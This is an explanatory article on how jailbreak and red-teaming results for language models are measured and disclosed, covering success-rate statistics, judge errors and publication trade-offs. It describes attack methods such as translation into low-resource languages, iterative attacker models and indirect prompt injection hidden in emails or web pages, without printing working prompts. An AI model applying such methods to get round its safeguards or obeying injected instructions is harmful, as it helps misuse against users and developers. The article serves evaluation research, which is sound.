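# How much detail to publish about successful attacks on AI models: aggregate figures, individual examples and disclosure rules

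## What a report of an attack test contains

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, including requests for help with weapons, malware or fraud. This training sometimes fails, and researchers look for the failures by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

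The text of a successful attack is evidence of a weakness, and sometimes it can also be used to exploit that weakness, so red-teamers have to decide how much to publish. Some papers give one percentage, while others reproduce whole exchanges. Papers also differ in how much they disclose about the instructions given to testers, who may be people or programs. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these instructions across 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some teams publish them in full in an appendix or code repository, some withhold them to prevent misuse, and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions at all.

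### One test, from request to rate

Suppose a developer has decided that its model should not teach anyone to fold paper aeroplanes. A tester asks, "How do I fold a paper aeroplane that crosses a classroom?", and the model refuses. That question is the harmful request. The tester then uses an attack to change what the model receives, and sends the result, which is called the attack prompt. This time the model answers with eight folding steps.

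The judge is the person or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, though in the crudest case a program just searches the answer for phrases of refusal. Suppose a model gives eight steps for flying an aeroplane, but an error in step six would make it crash. The program would record a success because it finds no refusal, while a judge who asks whether the answer could help anybody fly would record a failure.

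Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, illustrate the same problem with a request for fake news. The model replies with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. Phrase-matching counts this as a successful attack. Automated classifiers and language-model judges can count it or not, depending on whether their criteria cover misinformation, and a human may decide that it could not plausibly hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the request asked from whether the output could cause harm, two questions that judges tend to mix. Their own labelling rules weigh the two by topic. For weapons or hacking, an answer with steps counts as a success even if the steps would not work, while fake news counts only if harm is plausible.

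In the aeroplane example, the tester writes 50 forbidden requests, 25 about aeroplanes and 25 about paper boats, and tries each one once on models A and B, which gives 100 labels. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, that the judge scores as successful. If 15 of the 100 labels are successes, the ASR is 15%. This figure depends heavily on the judge and on how many tries each request gets. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report an ASR.

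### The levels of detail

There are several levels of detail a report can give between that 15% figure and the complete record of the test. The table lists them in order, using the aeroplane test as the example.

| Level | What the paper would print | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Headline rate | 15% of attempts succeeded | Readers learn the overall size of the problem. |
| Breakdown by model and type of harm | Model A 24%, model B 6%; aeroplanes 28%, boats 2% | Readers see where the failures cluster. |
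| Item-level labels without text | Request 17: success on A, refusal on B | Readers can recompute the totals and see which items fail together. |
| Sanitized example | "How do I fold a napkin into a fan?" | Readers get an idea of what a test item looks like. |
| Real prompts | The exact text that the tester sent | Readers can run the test again. |
| Real answers | The eight folding steps | Readers can check the judge's labels. |
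| Code that generates attacks | A program that writes a new attack prompt for any request | Readers can test models and topics that the paper never covered. |

Aggregate reporting consists of the headline rate and the breakdowns, which give totals and averages without the individual prompts and answers. Example-level reporting means printing individual prompts, answers or both, with their scores. Many papers include some rows of the table and skip others.

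The public mostly sees headline rates. NIST, the US standards institute, announced that a common jailbreaking technique got DeepSeek's most secure model to respond to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for US reference models. The full evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), but a single pooled figure doesn't show how the US models differed from one another. Developers often report the share of requests refused instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

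Some reports don't give even a success rate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says it found "dozens of vulnerabilities", some of them new universal jailbreaks, when it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test safeguards against biological misuse. Earlier, in May 2024, the institute (then the AI Safety Institute) published jailbreak results for five chatbots identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Readers could not tell whose chatbots were vulnerable.

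One small study shows what the next rows of the table are good for. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, set a specially trained attacker model against three commercial models on five harmful objectives, with one conversation for each pairing and at most ten rounds in each. Three models acted as judges. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, a headline rate of 26.7%. The breakdown by model is two out of five for Claude Opus 4.6 and one out of five each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. By type of harm, misinformation succeeded in two conversations of three, social engineering in one of three, malicious code in one of six, and privacy violation in none of three. (With one run per pairing these are anecdotes about the models, as Owiredu-Ashley himself stresses. They still work as an illustration of reporting.)

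He also publishes the score of every round of every conversation, without the text. These conversation-level results contradict his claim that the ordering of harm types, with misinformation the most vulnerable and privacy the most resistant, was consistent across all three models. The two successful misinformation attacks were against Claude and Gemini, while the only jailbreak of GPT-5.2 was a phishing email, so that model was most vulnerable to social engineering and resisted misinformation. A careful reader could have found the error from the two breakdowns alone. Misinformation failed against one of the three models, yet every model was jailbroken at least once, so that model must have been jailbroken with another type of harm. But only the conversation-level results show which model it was.

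Sanitized examples are harmless stand-ins with the same form as a withheld prompt, and they vary widely in what they hide. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) pairs a request for a tutorial on making a bomb with one for a tutorial on making a book. These pairs were made as matched inputs for an experiment, but they show how a stand-in can keep the sentence form while removing the danger. In *REPRO* (2026), which presents an automated red-teaming tool, most printed attacks are structural patterns with a placeholder for the harmful goal. This is a weaker kind of sanitizing because the placeholder hides the topic but leaves the form of the attack visible, so a reader could in principle put a goal back in.

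*REPRO* also includes one complete attack and response so that readers can see an output that is actually harmful, as opposed to a quirk of the scoring. This is the standard argument for printing responses. One pair is enough to show that such outputs exist, but hardly enough to show how common they are. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) has an appendix of sample prompts and responses with severity scores, under a content warning. In the single-turn chats behind that paper, the median prompt was 95 characters long and the median response was 1,004, so most of the text in a full exchange is usually the model's.

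Code comes last in the table because it lets a reader go beyond the original test. Some papers that otherwise disclose little still include it. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) reports aggregate results, citing the risk that others may misuse techniques for generating attacks, but its supplementary material includes code for reproducing the results.

### Method, prompt and answer

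An attack has three parts that can be published separately, and much confusion about disclosure comes from treating them as one. A method is a general way of making attack prompts, or of getting past a model's refusals by other means. A working prompt is a particular text that succeeded against a particular model. A harmful answer is what the model wrote in response. In the aeroplane test, these are the tester's technique, the message she sent, and the eight folding steps.

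Owiredu-Ashley publishes his method but withholds the exact wording of his prompts and the descriptions of two of his five objectives. He names the broad families of framing that worked, all of which earlier papers had described. It is unclear whether the models' answers are public. In the abstract he promises to release every artifact except the attack prompts, and he lists the conversation logs among his contributions, but in the ethics section he says the generated content is kept in secured research logs and has not been distributed.

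The opposite choice, publishing prompts without harmful answers, is easy when the harm is an action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent would read, such as an email or a web page. An attack could succeed by getting the agent to mark an urgent contract email as read. The team published 95 of the successful attacks and had no harmful answers to withhold.

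Wan and colleagues come close to publishing only the models' answers. One of the two attacks in their experiment alters the model itself and leaves the request in plain words, so it involves no special prompt. They are releasing the responses, with the judges' decisions and a content warning, but not the altered models.

The distinction matters because prompts, methods and answers do not all become obsolete when a model is fixed. A developer can often block a particular prompt with the next update. A method may outlast many such fixes because it can produce new prompts. A published answer that contains a correct and dangerous procedure remains dangerous however the model is changed. Many "successful" answers contain no such procedure, as the example of the pizza-powered Tesla shows.

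Owiredu-Ashley's choice of what to release is odd. He withholds his prompts because exact templates could help attackers without much benefit to research, but he lists the trained attacker model among the things he releases. He built that model because ordinary ones made poor attackers. In his preliminary runs, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. The missing prompts are probably a small obstacle for a reader with the hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model.

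### The dispute

People who favour publication argue from the scientific rule that a result counts only once somebody else can check it. A success rate summarises many judgments about individual texts. Outsiders who can't read those texts can't tell whether a high rate reflects a real weakness in the model or a lenient judge. A company can then advertise its own model as robust, or a rival's as fragile, using numbers that nobody can contest. Feffer and colleagues even call results "uninterpretable" without the instructions that produced them.

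People who favour withholding answer that some of this evidence, unlike most scientific data, can be used directly to cause harm. Researchers call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Copying a working prompt takes no skill, and its author cannot recall it after publication. Attackers also have many systems to target. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* acknowledges that every system the institute tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass.

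A joke headline is plainly safe to publish, while a usable weapons procedure should plainly be withheld, since readers don't need to see it to believe that a model produced it. The hard cases lie between these, especially prompts that still work and code that generates more of them.

### Who has to choose

Academics face the choice of how much to publish when they submit a paper, since reviewers want proof but the appendix that provides it will be open to everyone. Independent researchers face the same choice with fewer resources and often nobody to consult. Owiredu-Ashley, who had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them, decided to let researchers ask him for the withheld material. This is a simple form of controlled access, in which only people who apply and pass some vetting receive the material. He did not warn the three companies before publishing because he judged that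 he had found no new technical vulnerability. *REPRO* states a plan to notify vendors before submission when future work finds new attack structures. That is a step towards coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the affected developer first and publish after a fix or an agreed waiting period, called an embargo.

When AI developers report on their own products, they can see everything and choose what to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts covering biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. It gives the share that the model refused in each area, with confidence intervals, but prints none of the prompts. According to the card, attacker models wrote the prompts, half came from an attacker kept out of training, and the test bypassed the live product's extra safeguards. Government institutes, by contrast, depend on cooperation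 with the companies whose models they test for much of their testing.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition that the red-teaming company Gray Swan ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British and American government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The organisers gave different readers different amounts of detail. Everyone can read the success rates, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and download the test environment without the attack texts. The 95 public attacks all worked on Qwen, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), but on none of the closed commercial models. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and the two government institutes received the full data.

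## What an attack success rate tells the reader and what it hides

The 0.5% attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition is a share of attempts, so every failed retry lowered it. Many jailbreak papers instead report the share of requests for which at least one of several attempts worked. The two rates can differ greatly for the same set of answers.

### The formula

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version like this:

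$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for at least one}\ t\le K\big]$$

Here $q_i$ is one of $n$ harmful requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer on attempt $t$, and $K$ is the maximum number of attempts per request. The judge $J$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The ASR is the share of requests with at least one successful answer. If ten requests get ten attempts each, and six yield one successful answer while the other four yield none, the ASR is 60%, although only 6% of the answers succeeded.

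Whoever runs the test chooses the requests, the number of attempts, the judge, and how to average over models, attacks and types of harm. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing rates that rest on different choices to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. They found the same flaw in well-cited jailbreak papers. They also found that many papers define attack success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their published code.

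### The requests

Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods. The models in that evaluation had answered between 31% and 52% of them without any attack, and between 80% and 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or the requests, one of which asks for tips on using adult dating apps, weren't very harmful.

The category of political activities had similar problems. The earlier evaluation had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy for one of the ten requests, was borderline for seven and was clearly fine for two. Several requests only ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, so answering yes doesn't carry out the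 forbidden task.

The difficulty of the requests also affects breakdowns by type of harm. A model may score worse on fraud than on weapons because the fraud requests were easier to answer, and evaluators currently have no principled way to match difficulty across categories. A breakdown is still useful for comparing two models on the same category, since both received the same requests.

### The number of attempts

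If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each try independently succeeds with probability $p$ = 5%, the chance of at least one success is 5% after one try, 40% after 10 and 99.4% after 100, even though the attack is no more likely to work on any single try.

The assumption that tries are independent doesn't hold in real tests, partly because requests differ in difficulty. If half of the requests succeed on 10% of tries and the other half never do, the average is still 5% per try, but the ASR is 33% after 10 tries and only 50% after 100, and more tries can't raise it further. Some attacks also use each refusal to write the next prompt, so their later tries may work better than their earlier ones. Readers therefore need results for each request to convert a one-try ASR into a 100-try ASR, or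 the other way round.

Nguyen and colleagues ran this test on Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model. They sent it 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak at all. With one try per request, none succeeded according to their most demanding judge. With 100 tries, half of them did. (One of the team also read the answers and put the figure at about 42%, which they call an informal estimate.)

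One attack can look much better than another because it was given more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported an ASR of 89% for its new method and 31% for an established one. The paper collected 392 answers per request for the new method and only one for the established method. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

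They then sent each of the 160 requests described above to Llama 2 7B 50 times, unmodified, with settings that make answers more varied. This gave an ASR of 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had a reported ASR of 88% on the same model with about as many tries, but the judges weren't identical, so the five-point gap means little. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent success therefore seems to come from repeated tries. A paper can avoid this confusion by also reporting the ASR for unmodified requests at the same number of tries.

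Changing a test's limits can even reverse the ranking of attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on the model Vicuna, an attack that rewords requests scored 64% and one called DeepInception scored 32%. The rewording attack could collect up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception got one. When the team capped both at five, the rewording attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The new cap also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

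### The judge's errors

The same study scored eight attacks on three small models with three judges. One judge searched for refusal phrases, and another was a trained classifier. The third was a Qwen3 model that used the rubric of StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark, to rate how specific and convincing each answer was. Averaged over all attacks and models, the attack success rate was 68.3% with the phrase search, 20.0% with the classifier and 26.8% with the Qwen3 judge.

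Phrase search and the Qwen3 judge differed most on attacks that use languages with little training data. These attacks had an ASR of 96.0% by phrase search, the highest of the eight, and 2.7% by Qwen3, the lowest. The team read 50 of the answers from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Phrase search counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives no help. The classifier was stricter than Qwen3 on some attacks and more lenient on others. It counted no successes for DeepInception, where Qwen3 counted 37.3%, but it scored the language attacks far higher than Qwen3 did. Without human labels for the same answers, nobody can tell which judge was wrong.

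Where human labels exist, two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge scores as successes. The false-positive rate is the share of failures that it scores as successes by mistake. With one answer per request, the rate a paper reports will on average be

$$\text{observed}=\text{sensitivity}\times\text{true}+\text{false-positive rate}\times(1-\text{true})$$

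Suppose 20% of attacks actually succeed, and the judge correctly flags 95% of those but also flags 15% of the failed attacks as successes. The reported success rate would be 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.31, or 31%, and more than a third of the reported successes would be false. With the same judge, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a reported success rate of 15%.

A reader who knows the error rates can undo the damage. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

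$$\text{true}=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity}-\text{false-positive rate}}=\frac{0.31-0.15}{0.95-0.15}=0.20$$

For this, the paper has to report the observed rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. A single accuracy figure isn't enough because it doesn't separate missed successes from false alarms.

The reader also needs sample sizes to work out a confidence interval, the range that allows for chance. Suppose the 31% comes from 200 requests with one answer each. The usual 95% interval runs from about 25% to 37% and misses the true rate, because it allows for chance in the sample but not for a biased judge. If the authors measured the judge's error rates on 100 real successes and 100 real failures, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a much wider interval, about 8% to 30%, which contains the true rate.

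Correcting for the judge's errors gets harder when each request has many tries, because every extra answer gives the judge another chance to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successes over 50 independent tries. Authors who report the best of many answers should therefore measure the judge's errors for the whole procedure, including the step that picks the answer.

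A judge's error rates can also differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge misses more successful attacks on one system and raises more false alarms on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a paper in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the order with 64% and 36%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks authors to justify using one set of error rates for several models.

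### Where the error rates come from

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) seems to be a convenient place to look up a judge's error rates. It compares six common judges on two sets of human-labelled English answers, one of 400 and one of 330. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model to run, and Mu gave all five the same one so that differences between them would come from their instructions and scoring methods.

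A judge called JADES did best, agreeing with the human labels on 95.2% of the smaller set and 92.3% of the larger one. On the larger set, its false-positive rate was 5.8%, and HarmBench's classifier reached 88.3% agreement. The JADES team also built the larger set, which may have helped JADES, but it led on the smaller set too, which came from the makers of a rival judge.

Mu's figures also show that an inaccurate judge can produce an ASR close to the human one. On the smaller set, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the answers it called successful were successful. The published figures imply about 30 false alarms and 18 misses among the 330 answers. These errors partly cancel, so the judge's ASR is roughly 26%, compared with 22% from the humans. A reader who saw only those two rates would think the judge was fine, although it mislabelled 48 answers.

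*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for automated judges. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave under attack, all of which one automated judge had flagged as harmful. The humans agreed in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper says 22% were harmless, but its own counts and score distribution suggest that 22% were harmful.) The share was this low even though the labellers counted an answer as harmful whenever the model was trying to comply, including when its instructions would fail in practice. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the average performance of four other judges was only slightly better than chance, and these included the HarmBench classifier that did well in Mu's comparison.

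The choice of which answers to label probably explains much of the disagreement. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only answers that one judge had already marked as successful, so their sample is full of hard cases and can't show how many successes that judge missed. But these are the cases that matter for an attack that generates thousands of answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because it will find the judge's errors as well as the model's weaknesses.

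A judge's error rates depend on the attacks and models in the test, so authors can't safely reuse rates from another paper. They need to have people label a sample of the answers from their own test, including some that the judge scored as failed attacks.

### Repeating the same prompt

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, describe a prompt that worked in only five of ten repeats, though it came from an attack with a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 80%. They conclude that ASR isn't stable and that published figures are inflated.

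The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 80% came from a closed commercial model and the ten repeats from an open-weight one. Even on a single model, both figures could be right. An ASR of 80% can mean that a long search found at least one working prompt for eight requests in ten, which doesn't measure how reliably each prompt works afterwards. The search result matters to somebody who only wants one harmful answer, but a developer checking whether a fix has worked needs the repeats, because a prompt that fails once may succeed on the next try.

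Their main experiment is more informative. They ran four attacks on five open-weight models and had two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, judge the results. They counted a prompt as successful only if the judge returned "harmful" every time. Requiring ten such verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points. For an attack called PAIR, it fell from 96% to 80%.

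The drop disappeared when the judge's randomness was switched off, so all of it came from the judge giving different verdicts on the same material. At the highest randomness setting tested, one attack's ten-verdict rate fell from 86% to 32%. The ranking of the attacks changed less than the rates did.

Requiring a judge to label an answer harmful ten times in a row can only lower the success rate, and it discards real successes along with false ones. If a judge recognises a harmful answer 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, it will do so ten times in a row only about 60% of the time. The lower figures are therefore not necessarily more accurate, although Monteuuis and colleagues treat them as such. A simpler remedy is to turn off the judge's randomness and report the setting, which makes the verdict repeatable but not necessarily correct.

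### The averaging

Most headline rates pool several categories of harm, so the result depends on how many requests each category contains. In the aeroplane test, the rates were 28% for aeroplanes and 2% for paper boats, with 25 requests each, giving an overall rate of 15%. With 45 aeroplane requests and five about boats, the same two models would have scored 25%. Giving each category equal weight would bring the figure back to 15%. Either weighting is acceptable, but the paper has to state which one it used.

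An average ASR also depends on which tests it includes. Nguyen and colleagues' overall ASR under the Qwen3 judge is 26.8% across the eight attacks, but 24.7% if it also includes the runs with no attack.

Many attacks come in variants, and authors often report only the variant that did best. Suppose that, out of 50 requests, one variant succeeds on requests 1 to 15 and another on requests 11 to 22. The better variant has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 22 requests, or 44%. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found that the best variant in each of two attack families missed requests on which other variants succeeded, so a developer who fixed only what the best variant exposed would leave those requests open. They want papers to report how success varies across all tested variants and how many extra requests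 the others reach.

### Many answers to few requests

A paper that collects 100 answers to each of ten requests has 1,000 labels, but a confidence interval shouldn't treat them as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, because answers to the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians call this clustering. In the extreme case, where three requests always work and seven never do, the 99 answers after the first add no information about each request, and the paper has in effect observed three successes in ten.

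The standard adjustment uses the correlation $\rho$ between answers to the same request. With $N$ answers in total and $m$ per request, the effective sample size is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 20 independent ones. For an observed rate of 30%, the margin of error is then about 20 points either way, compared with about 3 points if all 1,000 are treated as independent. Collecting more answers per request makes the estimate for each of those ten requests more precise, but estimating how the model treats requests in general requires testing more requests.

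Monteuuis and colleagues' intervals have this problem. Their appendix calculates them from 5,000 results, five runs of each of 1,000 prompts, and treats every result as independent. Elsewhere the paper describes an evaluation set of ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points. At an observed rate of 50%, 5,000 independent results would give a margin of about 1.4 points, while ten prompts would give an interval from 24% to 76%. The reader can't tell from the paper which is closer to the truth, and several of the reported effects are smaller than the width of the wider interval.

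The usual remedy is to calculate one result per request and base the interval on how much those results vary between requests. When authors compare two models on the same requests, they should use the difference on each request, since a hard request is often hard for both. Neither method accounts for random variation in the attack itself, which may find a good prompt on one run and miss it on the next. Measuring that variation requires repeating the entire experiment. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this. They count their 100 answers per request as one experiment and claim no statistical significance for any of their differences.

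### What an aggregate report can print

Authors can disclose nearly all of these choices without printing a single attack prompt or harmful answer. The table applies the above studies' recommendations to the aeroplane test, with invented figures where the test has none.

| Detail | What the paper would print | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of requests | 50 requests, 25 on aeroplanes and 25 on boats, written by one tester; none dropped after testing | Check whether the authors picked easy or harmless targets |
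| Definition of success | The answer contains steps that would produce a working aeroplane or boat | Tell real help from a missing refusal |
| Attempts | One per request; for longer tests, the rates after 1, 10 and 100 tries and the rule for stopping | Compare attacks at the same budget |
| Baseline | 2% for unmodified requests with the same number of tries | See what the attack added |
| Judge | Name, version, scoring threshold, randomness off | Run the same judge on other answers |
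| Judge's errors | Scored 95 of 100 real successes and 2 of 100 real failures as successes, with separate figures for models A and B | Correct the 15% to 14% |
| Uncertainty | A 95% interval based on differences between requests; three complete runs | Judge whether a gap between models could be luck |
| Breakdowns | 12 of 50 on model A, 3 of 50 on model B, and the same for each type of harm | Recompute the total with other weights |

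Counts are better than percentages here because readers can use them to recalculate the other figures. The definition of success may have to change with the type of harm. Nguyen and colleagues point out that help with a dangerous activity may do damage only if the steps are correct, whereas an abusive message can be harmful as it stands.

Most of these details are of little use to an attacker. The main exception is breakdowns by method and model, which can show which published attack to try against which product. Authors can replace method names with broad families in the public version and give the developer the full table. But they can't report details later if they didn't record them. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough to reanalyse.

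## What outsiders can check when prompts and answers are published

Readers of an aggregate report have to trust the labels behind the rate, even if the report includes every detail in the table above. They may know how often the judge erred on a sample, but they can't check the label on a particular request themselves. Published prompts and answers let them do that, though which checks they can make depends on which texts are published.

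| Check | What the authors have to publish | What a reader might find in the aeroplane test |
|---|---|---|
| Read the requests | The 50 requests | One "forbidden" request only asks who invented the paper aeroplane |
| Look for usable help | Requests and complete answers | The eight steps never mention where to fold |
| Score the answers again | Requests, answers and original labels | A second judge counts 9 successes where the first counted 15 |
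| Rerun the attack | Attack prompts, model version and settings | A message that worked on model A fails on its successor |
| Test or train a defence | Attack prompts, ideally many | A filter stops 12 of the 15 successful messages |

### The Scots Gaelic replication

In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. As an example, their paper included GPT-4's answer to a request for bomb-making instructions, translated back into English. The answer began with a claim that household items were enough, followed by a numbered list. The paper cut the list off during the first step.

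Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce that answer. They translated the same request with the same service, sent it to GPT-4 and printed three complete answers, because the model's output varied even at the lowest randomness setting. All three begin much like the original, then advise the reader to plan the device, gather materials such as wood or metal, assemble them and test the result. None names an explosive. For the test, one answer reads, "If you are satisfied with the result, you are done!", and advises a dissatisfied reader only to make "the necessary changes".

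A program that searches for refusal phrases would count all three answers as successes, and a person who saw only the first lines might too. Cutting off a potentially dangerous answer is a natural precaution, but here it also removed the text that would have shown how little the answer contained.

The replication covers only three answers to one request, and correcting the 43% rate would require the answers to all the other requests. Souly and colleagues found similarly empty answers from several other jailbreaks, but they describe this as a qualitative impression. Their systematic evidence comes from StrongREJECT, the benchmark they built in response.

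### Requests that were never harmful

Researchers share lists of harmful requests, so anyone can check them for flawed ones, as Chouldechova and colleagues did with their 160. Souly and colleagues had earlier found similar problems in other lists. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests written by a language model, 24 ask for bomb-making instructions, so a weakness on that one topic counts 24 times. Another list includes "Do I have cancer based on these symptoms?" without giving any symptoms. A third asks about marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places, and GPT-4 answered without a jailbreak. A fourth asks for classified information about nuclear weapons, which the model hopefully never learned.

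To build StrongREJECT, the team filtered 1,311 requests from seven earlier sources and kept 92 (7%). They removed requests that were vague, impossible to answer, or answered by popular models without any attack. They also removed near-duplicates, overlapping requests and requests whose answers would reveal dangerous information, so removal doesn't mean that a request was defective. They then added 221 requests to make 313, with at least 50 in each of six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crime, hate, disinformation, violence and sexual content.

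They also chose requests whose answers researchers could publish. A person without expertise should be able to write a top-scoring answer to any of them in under an hour with a search engine, so the answers are easy to check and publishing them reveals little. But the benchmark can't measure how much a jailbroken model would help with something that is hard to find out, which is where the most serious risks are.

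### Scoring the same answers again

StrongREJECT's main judge is a language model that decides whether an answer refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the benchmark calculates

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0. An answer that complies and gets 2 out of 5 for specificity and 4 out of 5 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.75)/2 = 0.5. Under its instructions, the judge must also count an answer with no specific help as a refusal, so answers like those in Scots Gaelic should score 0. But neither rating measures correctness directly, so a fluent recipe could still score well even if it contains an error that makes it fail.

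The team then compared nine judges on the same 1,361 answers, which four models gave to 60 of the requests under 17 jailbreaks. Five labellers rated the answers, and the team treated the median rating as correct. The table shows the results for four of the judges. Human and automated scores both run from 0 to 1, and a positive bias means that the judge rated jailbreaks as more successful than people did.

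| Judge | Bias | Average error, all answers | Average error, answers that people scored above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| StrongREJECT, main version | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The moderation tool missed most of the harm in the harmful answers, but its average error was only 0.20 because most answers were harmless. The published figures imply that people gave about three-quarters of the answers a zero, and the tool gave those answers very low scores too. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, phrase search's ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with the human ranking (−0.39), while the correlation for StrongREJECT's main judge was 0.85.

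Souly and colleagues compared their own judge with its rivals on their own requests, which may have favoured it. The HarmBench classifier did nearly as well in that test but worse in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), where three experts labelled 300 answers, 100 of them to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The classifier agreed with the experts on 78.3% of the answers and wrongly flagged 27% of the answers they considered harmless. Phrase search did worse still. Its published error rates imply that it counted 222 of the 300 answers as harmful, about twice the experts' 110.

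Chao and colleagues put the prompts and answers online with the experts' labels. Anyone can therefore test a new judge against those labels or dispute them.

### Attacks that make answers worse

Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks often make a model's answers less useful. This is hard to detect in an ordinary test, because a poor answer could mean either that the model is still partly refusing or that the jailbreak has made it less capable. They ran two experiments to separate these explanations.

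In the first experiment, the researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to all 313 requests and sent the results to Dolphin, an open-weight model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak, so differences between jailbreaks should come from the quality of its answers. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to produce lower scores.

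This helps explain why judges that only look for refusals overrate jailbreaks. But the emptiness of the Scots Gaelic answers is a poor reason to dismiss jailbreaks in general, because some did get useful answers, especially two that use one language model to persuade another. An attacker who tried all 37 jailbreaks on every request and kept the best answer would have scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on each of the three safety-trained models. That figure is probably a little high, because choosing the best of 37 scores favours answers that the judge overrated.

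### An archive of working prompts

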